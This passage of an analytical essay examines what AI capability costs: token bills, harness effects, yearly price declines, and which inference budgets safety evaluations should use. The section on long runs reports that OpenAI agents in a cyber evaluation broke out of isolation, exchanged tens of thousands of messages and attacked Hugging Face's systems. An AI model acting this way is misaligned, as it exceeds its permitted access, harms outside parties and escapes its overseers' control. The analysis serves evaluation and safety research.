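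| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | 24.2 million | 208.7 million |
| Price per million | $25 | $3 |
| Cost of thinking | $605 | $626 |
| Prompts and visible answers | $163 | $17 |
| Total | $768 | $643 |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote 8.6 times as many thinking tokens as Opus at about an eighth of the price per token, so the two models' thinking cost nearly the same. Prompts and visible answers made Opus more expensive overall, but it still used far fewer tokens in total. Even at Opus's input price of $5 per million tokens, $163 buys only about 33 million. A 17 percent discount on Opus would have made it the cheaper model, with the same token counts.

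List prices don't show what a model costs to use. Gemini 3 Flash's list price is 78 percent lower than GPT-5.2's, yet its total bill was 22 percent higher. Which model costs less also depends on the task. GPT-5.2 cost less than Opus on competition mathematics ($6.19 against $9.45) but more on factual questions ($68.70 against $41.20). Comparing the models' capability within a budget would also require their scores.

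### One model in two harnesses

A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

In the standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at six settings of reasoning effort:

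| Effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Every run with the adapter scored higher and cost less than every run without it. On the combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens. Whenever the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning, the model probably had to redo it. In the standard harness, the highest effort setting was the cheapest, so the setting did not act as a budget.

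OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9 percent for the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* fairly objects that people compared this score with the 7.8 percent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two figures came from different tests. But its headline overstates the harness's role. The harness is an adapter that mostly preserves reasoning Astra itself produced, and nobody has shown that a weaker model would score 99.9 percent with it.

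ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard harness compares models through the same simple interface, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. The adapter result is more useful to a customer who will use those features.

A standard harness gives every model the same interface, but that interface may suit some models much better than others. When Wisznia and colleagues reran agents without their earlier reasoning, the accuracy of four models fell by 9 to 23 percentage points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several texts. But on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, dropping the reasoning increased the number of tasks gpt-oss-20b solved from 3 to 20 out of 88.

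### Retries, checks, stored answers and hints

Sunehag describes two places to draw the system's boundary. If it encloses the whole workflow, the counted work includes writing prompts, producing drafts, checking them and choosing an answer. If it encloses only the model, a prompt written by the surrounding software is outside input, and the work of writing it is not counted.

Retries should normally count, since somebody pays for the failed attempts too. The cost of checking attempts is easier to overlook. Sunehag's example has 22 attempts before further training and 5 after it. If an attempt costs c after training and 0.2c before it, the totals are 5c and 4.4c, so the untrained state is cheaper. Adding a cost v for checking each attempt raises the totals to 5c + 5v and 4.4c + 22v. The untrained state is then cheaper only if a check costs less than about 3.5 percent of c. Having a person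 read every answer would usually cost much more than that.

Sun and colleagues found that users can often save money by starting at the lowest effort setting and raising it only when a check shows that the answer is wrong. This method matched or beat the highest effort setting on every model and benchmark, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. But the method requires a reliable check. A programmer may already have suitable tests, while someone asking for legal advice would have to pay to have the answer checked.

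Stored answers can make a system look more capable than it is. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the software project's history could contain the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and on 75.0 percent at the second-highest effort setting. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at that higher setting fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. Part of the apparent gain from more reasoning therefore came from looking up answers.

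Some stored work is acceptable. A programmer who calls a standard software library uses other people's work, and nobody expects them to write the library themselves. A reasonable rule is to treat a resource as outside the system only if users will have it too. Under this rule, a public library can stay outside the system, but a stored repair for the exact fault in the test cannot be available at all.

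When the system stores its own results, keeping them has a cost as well. Suppose r tokens of reasoning follow H tokens of earlier text and precede an answer of a tokens. If the server keeps the reasoning, every later token has to attend to those r tokens. If it drops the reasoning, it must recompute the answer once. Wisznia and colleagues show that the two cost the same after

L* = (a/r) × (c/β + H + (a + 1)/2)

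further tokens, provided that the server can reuse its other stored computation. With 20,000 tokens of earlier text and 2,000 of reasoning, Qwen3.6-27B breaks even after about 500 tokens if the answer has 7 tokens, and after about 290,000 if it has 4,000. These figures count only operations, and dropping the reasoning may also change what the model does next.

Hints in a prompt shift work from the model to the person who writes them. Smékal gave Kimi K3 different descriptions of the same programming faults. When the prompt contained the solution and the model only had to apply it, the cost was 5 to 19 percent of the cost with a full specification. Shortening that specification to a brief account of what the user wanted raised the cost by 29.7 percent. A company comparing two systems should therefore count the time its staff spend writing instructions, at least if one system needs more instruction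 than the other.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe the same shift outside the laboratory. Automated telephone systems reduce a company's wage bill, but callers spend more time and get more frustrated. If the system boundary includes only the company, the automation looks like a pure saving.

### Spreading the cost of training

Developers pay for training once, and users then benefit from it many times. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write the total cost over n uses as

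C + C¹ + C² + ... + Cⁿ

where C is the cost of building the system and each numbered term is the cost of one use, including any adaptation to the user. Early speech recognition needed hours of adjustment for each user, so its costs per use were high. As n grows, C divided by n shrinks towards zero, and the average cost approaches the cost of a single use.

Suppose the training that reduces Sunehag's 22 attempts to 5 costs $17,000, each attempt costs 10 cents both before and after training, and checking attempts is free. If a user runs all the attempts in parallel, a task costs $2.20 before training and $0.50 after it. The training saves $1.70 per task and pays for itself after 10,000 tasks. A user who runs the attempts one at a time and stops at the first success needs an average of 9.0 of the 22 attempts before training and 2.3 of the 5 after it. The training then saves 67 cents per task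 and pays for itself after about 25,000 tasks.

A developer deciding whether to train a model needs to spread the training cost over the model's uses. This is an awkward way to measure capability, though, because a model would become more capable within a given budget whenever more people used it. Any division of a general model's training cost among its many kinds of task is also partly arbitrary.

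Leaving training out altogether is no better, because it ignores the cost of preparation. A system that had stored every answer in advance, like Block's table, would then look extremely efficient. It seems best to report the cost of building the system separately from the cost of each use, so that readers can insert their own n. Buyers of an existing model can mostly ignore the building cost, since the developer has already paid it and the price includes any part passed on to them.

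### Larger tasks and larger shares of human cost

Inference costs, unlike training costs, recur with every use. If AI systems improve mainly by spending more on each answer, they may eventually cost more than the people they are meant to replace. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gives two reasons spending can rise. AI systems may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be costing more relative to a person doing the same task.

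Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. If an AI system does a one-hour task for $5 and an eight-hour task for $40, the longer task costs eight times as much, but each costs 5 percent of what a person would. If a one-hour task instead costs $50 because the system could not do it for $5, the cost rises from 5 to 50 percent of what a person would charge. Redwood Research uses the term *inference scaling* only for this second kind of increase, because it cannot continue for long before people become cheaper.

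In Redwood Research's rough picture, an AI system's cost first grows in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's does, but grows faster near the limit of the system's ability. For tasks with answers that are easy to check, Redwood Research suggests as an example that eight times the computation might double the length of task a system can do. The system's cost as a percentage of the human cost would then quadruple with each doubling of task length, from 5 percent to 20, then 80, and then 320.

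Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from doing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost, but its charts use invented data. AISI found that token use grew no faster than human time on its solved cyber tasks, which weakly supports this view.

Human-relative cost corrects for the size of the task, and it has a natural threshold because above 100 percent it is cheaper to employ a person. This makes it more useful than tokens for judging whether an improvement can continue. But it requires a human price, and people can disagree about what that price should include.

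ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also estimates that a player's brain, running on 20 watts, uses 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, about 19,000 times less than the payment. ARC Prize considers brain energy the closer proxy for comparison with AI, but Astra's bill of thousands of dollars covers more than electricity. A fair comparison would use either human wages and the price of running the AI, or the energy each uses. For a problem that no person has solved, there is no human cost to compare with.

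### Whether cost belongs to the model

Cost varies with harness, hardware, batching and price, so it is hard to treat as a property of the model alone. Verma attaches every cost figure to a particular model, software, hardware and workload. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) argues that a buyer pays for a whole contract, including the effort setting, the price schedule and the date. Still, part of the cost comes from the model itself, because its design determines how many operations each token takes and its training affects how many tokens it writes.

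Scores also depend on the set-up. Verma applied three rules for finding the final number to the same saved set of Qwen3-8B's answers to school mathematics problems, and the score ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 percent depending on the rule. Someone who leaves cost out because it depends on the set-up would have to explain why scores should stay in. They could reply that an evaluator can correct a bad scoring rule by reading the answers, whereas there is no correct batch size or price. This is a good reason to state the conditions with every cost, but not to omit the cost.

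Complexity theory offers a different reason for ignoring most of these choices. Tokenizers, chips and prices often change cost by a roughly constant factor, and complexity theorists disregard such factors because they want results that hold on any machine. This makes sense for very large problems. When each additional bit doubles the work of a search, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more bits in the same time.

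Evaluations, however, use fixed budgets and tasks of limited size. If one program takes 100n operations on an input of length n and another takes n², the first is more efficient by the standards of complexity theory, but the second takes fewer operations on every input shorter than 100. Constant factors also matter when performance rises slowly with spending. In AISI's example, a model's success rate rose from 5 to 30 percent as its budget grew 25-fold. If the rise was steady on a logarithmic scale, the factor of 22.5 that comes from batching alone would be worth about 24 percentage points.

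## Whether cost differences last

A defender of the function view can accept that inference cost matters today but consider this temporary. If a cheap system will soon do whatever an expensive one does now, a report on what the expensive system can do is only slightly premature. This argument works only if the price of a given level of performance falls quickly and the cheap system has the same capability as the expensive one.

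### Estimates from 1.7 to 50 times a year

In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI made an influential estimate of how fast inference prices fall. It chose a performance level, such as GPT-4's score of 33 percent on GPQA Diamond (a set of PhD-level science questions), and found the cheapest model at or above that level at each date. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price per token. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024 Phi 4, a small model, scored 53 percent and cost 12 cents per million tokens. The fitted line falls by a factor of 40 a year, while the first and last prices alone give a factor of about 27.

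Epoch AI repeated this for six benchmarks and several levels on each. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The highest rates come from short periods. Judging by the published data, the 900-fold rate is for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond and is based on four models released over seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in those months, and would have fallen 900-fold in a year only if it had kept falling at that pace for five more months.

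Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which depends on the number of tokens as well as their price. They used data from April 2024 to late 2025 and fitted the equation

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost for a fixed score. A value of −1.6 means that the cost falls by a factor of e^1.6, or about 5, each year, and −2.3 means a factor of 10.

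The main estimate excludes every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. In that estimate, the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. With all models included, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, there were only 21 observations, so the result is consistent with no progress. The rate also depended heavily on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and by only 1.7 for the lowest.

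*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the average model on sale instead of the cheapest. Zhu estimated the capability of 782 models from their scores on 64 benchmarks, then calculated the monthly change in price per token at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40 percent a year, a factor of 1.7. Other reasonable ways of handling suspect benchmarks and errors in the capability estimates gave annual falls of 29 to 59 percent.

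Part of the gap between 1.7 and 50 comes from comparing the average model with the cheapest. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above two fixed levels of capability, and those prices fell by factors of only 1.6 and 2.3 a year. His levels are the median and the 75th percentile of models on sale in January 2025, so they probably resemble the lower levels at which Gundlach and colleagues found slow declines. He also measured these falls from January 2025 onwards, about when Epoch AI's data end, and his main index didn't fall between January and July 2026. A factor of 50 a year is therefore a poor guide to current price declines, though this doesn't prove that progress has slowed.

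Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also found a slower decline. Token prices fell by a factor of 1.9 a year for economy models (halving every 1.10 years) and 1.6 a year for mid-tier models (halving every 1.55 years).

### Price per token and price per task

The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens as well as their price, as the bills for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed. If the price falls to a fifth but a new model writes eight times as many tokens, the task costs 60 percent more. This can easily happen with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, so Epoch AI left them out of its 2025 estimate. For the other models, it checked whether the cost of a whole evaluation had fallen as fast as the price per token, and found similar rates. Where the two rates differed most, one was a 200-fold fall per year and the other a 400-fold fall.

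The cost of a task can also fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent at high reasoning effort. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score at low effort. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell by a factor of only about 3 because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much.

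Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task across the market. The first version of his paper reported that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The revised version withdraws that result, since the direction of the trend depends on the method and the months it covers:

| Method | Months covered | Yearly change in price per task |
|---|---|---|
| One regression over all months | April 2025–July 2026 | +36% |
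| Rolling windows of 7 months | September 2025–July 2026 | +120% |
| Rolling windows of 13 months | March–July 2026 | −38% |

All three results are uncertain enough to be compatible with no change. Zhu's source also measured how many tokens each model uses per task only in July or August 2026, so he had to assume the same number for all earlier months. Even with better statistics, his series cannot show whether a model became more concise while it was on sale.

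### New models at old prices

The price of an individual model hardly changes. In Zhu's data, the list prices of models that stayed on sale fell by about 7 percent a year. The average price of the models on offer rose slightly, so the whole decline in the price of a given level of capability came from better models entering the market at similar prices. Half of that decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. There are exceptions, such as GPT-3, whose price dropped from $60 to $20 per million tokens in 2022.

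These studies are awkward for the function view because they measure the cost of reaching a score, and the cheaper system that reaches it is usually a different model with a different function. Phi 4 passed GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, but this does not show that it could do everything else GPT-4 could. Epoch AI warns that distilled models, which learn to imitate larger ones, tend to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may be partly an artefact of the tests.

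Training on test questions can have the same effect. Zhu used ten older benchmarks to compare early models with recent ones. He could test nine for signs of this contamination and found a suspicious pattern in six, though differences between generations of models could also explain it. Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it did change the estimated distances between them. In one version of the calculation, this reduced the yearly fall in price from 59 to 32 percent. Evaluators who agree on the ranking can therefore still disagree widely about how fast capability is getting cheaper.

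### ARC-AGI-1 from $3,000 to 52 cents

In December 2024, OpenAI's preview of o3 scored 88 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the visual puzzle benchmark, at its most expensive setting. It cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. In the essay that Forethought published a month later, Ord estimated how long this gap would last. Better algorithms had been reducing the computation needed by a factor of about 3 a year, and computation itself was getting about 1.4 times cheaper. Together they reduce the cost about 4 times a year, so a thousandfold fall would take

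ln(1,000) / ln(4) = 5.0 years.

Ord stressed that these rates were uncertain, and his best guess was that it would take less than six years.

In early 2026, little more than a year after o3's run, ARC Prize verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task. That is a higher score than o3's at nearly 5,800 times less cost, a fall of more than 1,000 times a year. The $3,000 per task for o3 was an early estimate, but even if the true cost had been only $300, the fall would still have been over 150 times a year.

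However, the starting point exaggerates how fast the cost fell. By Ord's figures, o3's cheaper setting used very roughly a hundredth of the computation, or about $30 per task, and scored 76 percent. Measured from there, the cost fell by a factor of about 30 a year. The last 12 percentage points were extremely expensive for o3, and any system pushed that far along its performance-cost curve will look wasteful compared with its successor. Developers also had more than a year to train models on this kind of puzzle, so some of the saving may not carry over to other tasks.

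Spending then moved to harder tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, where each GPT-6 Astra run cost more than $17,000. Gundlach and colleagues had found the same pattern on older benchmarks, where the cost of testing new models stayed flat or rose even as the cost of a given score fell. Running some models on SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

### Ord and Epoch AI on the inference burden

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) argues that AI progress will increasingly come with costs that recur with every use. He focuses on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks during training and is rewarded for success. In the first reasoning models, RL added only about 1 percent to the cost of training. But most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, which make every answer about 30 times as expensive.

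Ord also thinks more RL will not remove the need for long answers. On a chart that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times as much inference computation raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in RL computation raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half as much. At that rate, RL would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much computation to raise the score from 20 to 80 percent. Such increases were practical while RL was a tiny part of training, but by late 2025 he thought developers were close to using as much computation for RL as for the rest of training. He concludes that longer inference is the main way left to turn more computation into better results.

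Epoch AI agrees that models often need longer outputs to do harder tasks, and that these costs recur. It objects that Ord's related analysis of costs included only models that were the best available when they came out, which leaves out the cheaper models that later reach the same level. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 each year. If the first AI system able to copy a complicated web interface perfectly did so for $50,000, then at a tenfold yearly fall the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

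Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000. Ord read the slopes from a few points on a chart without numbers on its cost axis, and developers may have improved their RL methods since. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in computation, though at a much smaller scale than o1's training.

Ord and Epoch AI mostly describe costs for different buyers. Suppose that each year the hardest task the best model can do takes ten times as much computation as the year before, and that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls tenfold. Someone who always wants the best model's hardest work pays the same every year, while someone content with last year's level pays a tenth of what it cost then. Ord is right about the first buyer and Epoch AI about the second. The defence of the function view concerns the second buyer,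 because it claims only that today's capabilities will become cheap.

Even the first buyer may find the cost small. Redwood Research estimates that an attempt costs about 3 percent of what a person would charge on tasks so long that the best models succeed only half the time, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. If failures are easy to spot and retries are independent, a success takes two attempts on average, or about 6 percent of the human price, plus the cost of checking.

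### Waiting for a $10,000 task

Suppose an AI system can do a task today for $10,000, but the result is worth only $100. If the cost C falls by a factor of r each year and the value V stays the same, using the system pays after

t = ln(C/V) / ln(r) years.

Here C/V is 100, so at a tenfold fall the wait is ln(100)/ln(10) = 2 years. The other estimates give very different waits:

| Yearly fall | What the rate describes | Wait |
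|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Computing hardware alone | 14 years |
| 1.7 times | Average price per token at constant capability, 2025–26 | 9 years |
| 5 times | Cost of a given benchmark score, slower estimate | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | Cost of a given benchmark score, faster estimate | 2.0 years |
| 50 times | Median price per token at a fixed score, up to early 2025 | 1.2 years |

The middle rows are probably the best guide for a task whose cost depends on how many tokens it takes, because they include both the number of tokens and their price. But they are based on benchmark questions, and a company's own task may get cheaper more slowly if nobody trains models for it.

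Failed attempts lengthen the wait a little. If half of the attempts fail, an attempt has to cost $50 instead of $100, which takes another five months if costs fall 5-fold a year, or two months if they fall 50-fold. A drop in the task's value matters more. Customers may pay less for the task when competitors can also do it cheaply. If its value halves every year, the ratio of cost to value falls by a factor of only 2.5 a year instead of 5, and the wait rises from 2.9 to 5.0 years.

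These formulas describe a smooth fall in prices, but prices mostly drop when a new model comes out. The buyer might wait months longer than calculated, or less time if a model comes out early. The cost difference matters in the meantime, because the owner of a rival system that can do the same task for $50 can sell the service now, while the owner of the $10,000 system has to wait.

### What lowers the cost, and when it stops falling

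Some improvements make the same model cheaper to run. New chips do more arithmetic for the same money, and methods such as speculative decoding save time without changing the output. Others replace the model. Developers distil a large model into a smaller one, or train the next model to reason in fewer tokens, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Companies may also cut their profit margins when competitors appear.

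Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking only at the prices of open models. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They divided the price trend for these models by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year that they attribute to better algorithms, including better training. A large part of the fall in cost therefore probably comes from changes that alter the function. Under function-level equivalence, only cheaper hardware and software improvements that leave the function unchanged count towards the fall. At the hardware rate alone, a hundredfold fall takes 14 years.

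The fall in prices could also slow down. Epoch AI expects that below some size, a model is too small to be a good general agent however it was trained. Prices have fallen slowly at the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond, which might mean that cheap models are already near such a limit there. However, Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found evidence against a slowdown: prices fell faster after January 2024, even at performance levels that models had already reached.

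Prices can also rise while the technology improves. In another article, Epoch AI argues that a shortage of computing capacity will probably come soon and would make the best models more expensive to use. It expects everyday users to move to smaller models, which are improving fast enough to match today's best ones soon. A shortage would therefore delay cheap access to new capabilities more than to existing ones.

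For some tasks, no method is much more efficient than the one already in use. Merge sort needs only about 5 percent more comparisons than the proven minimum for 1,000 items, so any further large savings must come from faster or cheaper machines. Exhaustive search for a 1,000-bit proof would take about 10^283 seconds, and even if the search became ten times faster every year, about 276 years would pass before it could finish within one year. A better method might find many of these proofs sooner, but if P does not equal NP, as most experts believe, no method is fast for all of them.

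For most tasks people give language models, nobody has proved a minimum inference cost, so we can infer little from today's cost about how far it can fall. Similarly, nobody could have inferred the shortcut for Rule 102 from the amount of computation the simulator used.

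## Which budget a safety evaluation should use

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could contribute to serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. If they test with too small a budget, they may release a model without knowing what a rich attacker could do with it.

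If capability is the function alone, an evaluator should look for the highest performance anyone could get from the model, whatever the cost. If capability is instead relative to a budget, the evaluator should ask who might misuse the model, how much they could spend, and what they would get for the money.

Measuring a model's highest obtainable performance is the cautious choice, especially when a developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them and nobody knows who will run the model or how much they will spend. But even a cautious evaluator needs a spending limit. Without one, any model that can write an exhaustive search would count as able to break any encryption with a key of limited length, and the test would no longer distinguish between models. A natural limit is the most that any real attacker could spend. The highest obtainable performance is then the point on the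 performance-cost curve at that budget.

### Testing at several budgets and projecting upward

In June 2026, Brown argued that safety evaluations should also plot performance against computation. He said that evaluators run their tests at low budgets, while a state could spend over $10 million on a single task. Evaluators can't match that budget because they need many runs to estimate a success rate, and a thousand runs at $10 million each would cost $10 billion. Brown therefore proposed that they test at several budgets they can afford and extrapolate the curve to higher ones, with a stated uncertainty. In the summary of his conference talk, he also called for changes to preparedness frameworks, the documents in which developers set out which capabilities require which safeguards.

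As an invented example, suppose a model succeeds at some harmful task 5 percent of the time with $10 of inference, 20 percent with $100 and 35 percent with $1,000. Each tenfold increase in the budget adds 15 percentage points. The evaluator stops at $1,000 and projects the results for three possible attackers:

| Attacker | Budget per attempt | Success if the line continues | Success if the curve is flat after $1,000 |
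|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $100 | 20% ± 3 | 20% |
| Criminal group | $10,000 | 50% ± 9 | 35% |
| State | $10 million | 95% ± 21 | 35% |

The ± figures are 95 percent margins for sampling error. They assume that each measured success rate has a standard error of 3 points, which takes between about 50 and 250 runs per budget and costs about $270,000 in total. For a straight line through three equally spaced points, the standard error of a projection is then

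3 × √(1/3 + d²/2) points,

where d is the number of tenfold steps from the middle budget, here $100. The state is five steps away, which gives a standard error of 10.7 points and a margin of about 21. (The upper end exceeds 100 percent, so the line must bend somewhere.) Measuring the state's success rate directly, with the same standard error of 3 points, would take about 50 runs and cost about $500 million.

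The shape of the curve matters more than sampling error. The state's success rate could be anywhere from 35 percent to nearly 100, depending on whether the curve keeps rising. An evaluator who reported 95 percent with a margin of 21 points would be claiming to know that it does. But an evaluator who reported only the 35 percent measured at $1,000 would be assuming that a larger budget wouldn't help.

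### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

In early 2026, people disagreed about whether a product that gets more out of a model by spending more on inference needs its own safety report. Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini models, explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. Google first offered it for Gemini 3 as a setting that subscribers selected along with Gemini 3 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the visual puzzle benchmark, the setting raised the score from 31.1 to 45.1 percent at about 100 times the cost. Google said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that safety testers would get access before subscribers.

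An upgraded Deep Think then scored 84.6 percent on the same benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google released it without its own model card, which describes a model's limitations and safety tests. Critics thought such a large jump called for one. Google replied that the upgrade did not trigger the requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework, but that it had done additional safety testing and would share the results. Google had published a separate card for an earlier version, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), and The Decoder reported that this card included a review under the framework. Fortune (2025) had also reported criticism of Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card.

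Brown thought the critics were missing the real problem, which is that developers and safety organisations have not adapted to models whose abilities depend on inference computation. Developers wrote most of their frameworks around 2023, before extra computation at inference made much difference. Anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more computation could already get further than Deep Think. He suggested asking what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold. If evaluators had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, he argued, the release of Deep Think would probably have made little difference to safety, except by giving casual users easier access to a good scaffold.

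Building a good scaffold takes skill and experiments, so someone with $1,000 but no such skill may get little from an ordinary model. When a company sells the scaffold as a setting, that person gets more for the same $1,000. A high-budget test of the underlying model covers the new product only if the evaluator's scaffold was at least as good as the one the company later sells.

The upgraded Deep Think also ran on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google announced shortly afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so the new model accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the upgraded Deep Think, and the Deep Think mode for only 7.5. Brown's general point about budgets still holds, but an evaluator who tested Gemini 3 Pro at a high budget would have tested a different model from the one the upgraded Deep Think used.

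When Google did publish safety results, it concluded that Deep Think looked no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone after adjusting for its extra cost. This comparison makes sense for an attacker with a fixed budget, who could buy many attempts with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the price of one Deep Think answer. The unadjusted result matters more for a state that can easily pay for either.

### Behaviour that appears only in long runs

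The main objection to projection is that a model may do something in a long run that short runs give no sign of. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, no model finished all 32 steps with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who tested at 1, 3 and 10 million tokens would have recorded no completed attacks, and projecting from those results would have predicted none at larger budgets. Counting completed steps gives a curve that rises at smaller budgets, but this works only when the evaluator knows the steps in advance, and an attacker may find a different route.

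Long runs with many agents can also produce behaviour unrelated to the score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Even a carefully measured curve of one agent's success rate could not have predicted this. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they should not be able to reach.

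Developers have also found it difficult to project over much smaller increases. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy called for a safety margin covering a sixfold scale-up. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict this margin and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. That margin concerned the scaling of models, not the inference budget, so the two problems differ. But going from $1,000 to $10 million is a 10,000-fold increase, and there is little reason to expect more confident projections over that range.

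These objections are good reasons to distrust a narrow margin, but they don't make the results at low budgets a better estimate of what a state could do. Evaluators could combine the projection with a few very expensive runs, though these would be too few to measure a success rate. If ten runs all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent, since ten independent failures would then have a probability of 0.74^10, or about 5 percent. But a single success shows that the task is possible at that budget, and the records of the runs can reveal behaviour that shorter runs did not.

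### What people with little money can do

There are far more individuals with $100 than states with $10 million, so a model's success rate at low budgets determines how many people it makes dangerous. Suppose two models both succeed 95 percent of the time with $10 million, but with $100 one succeeds 20 percent of the time and the other almost never. Both pose much the same risk from states, but only the first also gives a dangerous ability to almost anyone who wants it.

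Rich attackers may also care about the low end of the curve, because they can make many cheap attempts instead of one expensive one. In the invented example, a criminal group with $10,000 could spend it all on one target and have a 50 percent chance of success, or spend $100 on each of 100 targets and expect 20 successes, if the success rate is the same for every target. The cheap attempts are the greater danger for crimes like extortion, where almost any victim will do, but the high end of the curve matters more for an attack on one well-defended target.

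High inference costs can also be a safeguard. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post written soon after o3 was announced, notes that a terrorist group might steal a model but would struggle to pay for much output. At o3's early cost, only wealthy organisations could use such a model at full strength. The post concludes that fewer actors could cause harm on their own, while the states with the most chips and electricity would gain an advantage.

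Falling prices weaken this safeguard. If prices fall tenfold each year, the individual in the example could afford the criminal group's attempt after two years. An evaluation that considers poor attackers only at current prices therefore goes out of date quickly. This is most serious for models with published weights, because the developer can't add safeguards later. If a model is available only through the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation and restrict access as prices fall. It may also notice a customer who suddenly spends millions, although small purchases are easier to hide among ordinary use.

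### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their thresholds mostly describe an outcome or a type of attacker and rarely mention the cost of inference.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has separate thresholds for existing chemical and biological weapons and for new ones. The threshold for existing weapons concerns help for people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold for new weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as "a program with millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhD graduates. Both thresholds fit the budget view because they identify an attacker. But the team's money also has to cover staff and laboratories, so an evaluator still has to decide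 how much of it to allow for inference.

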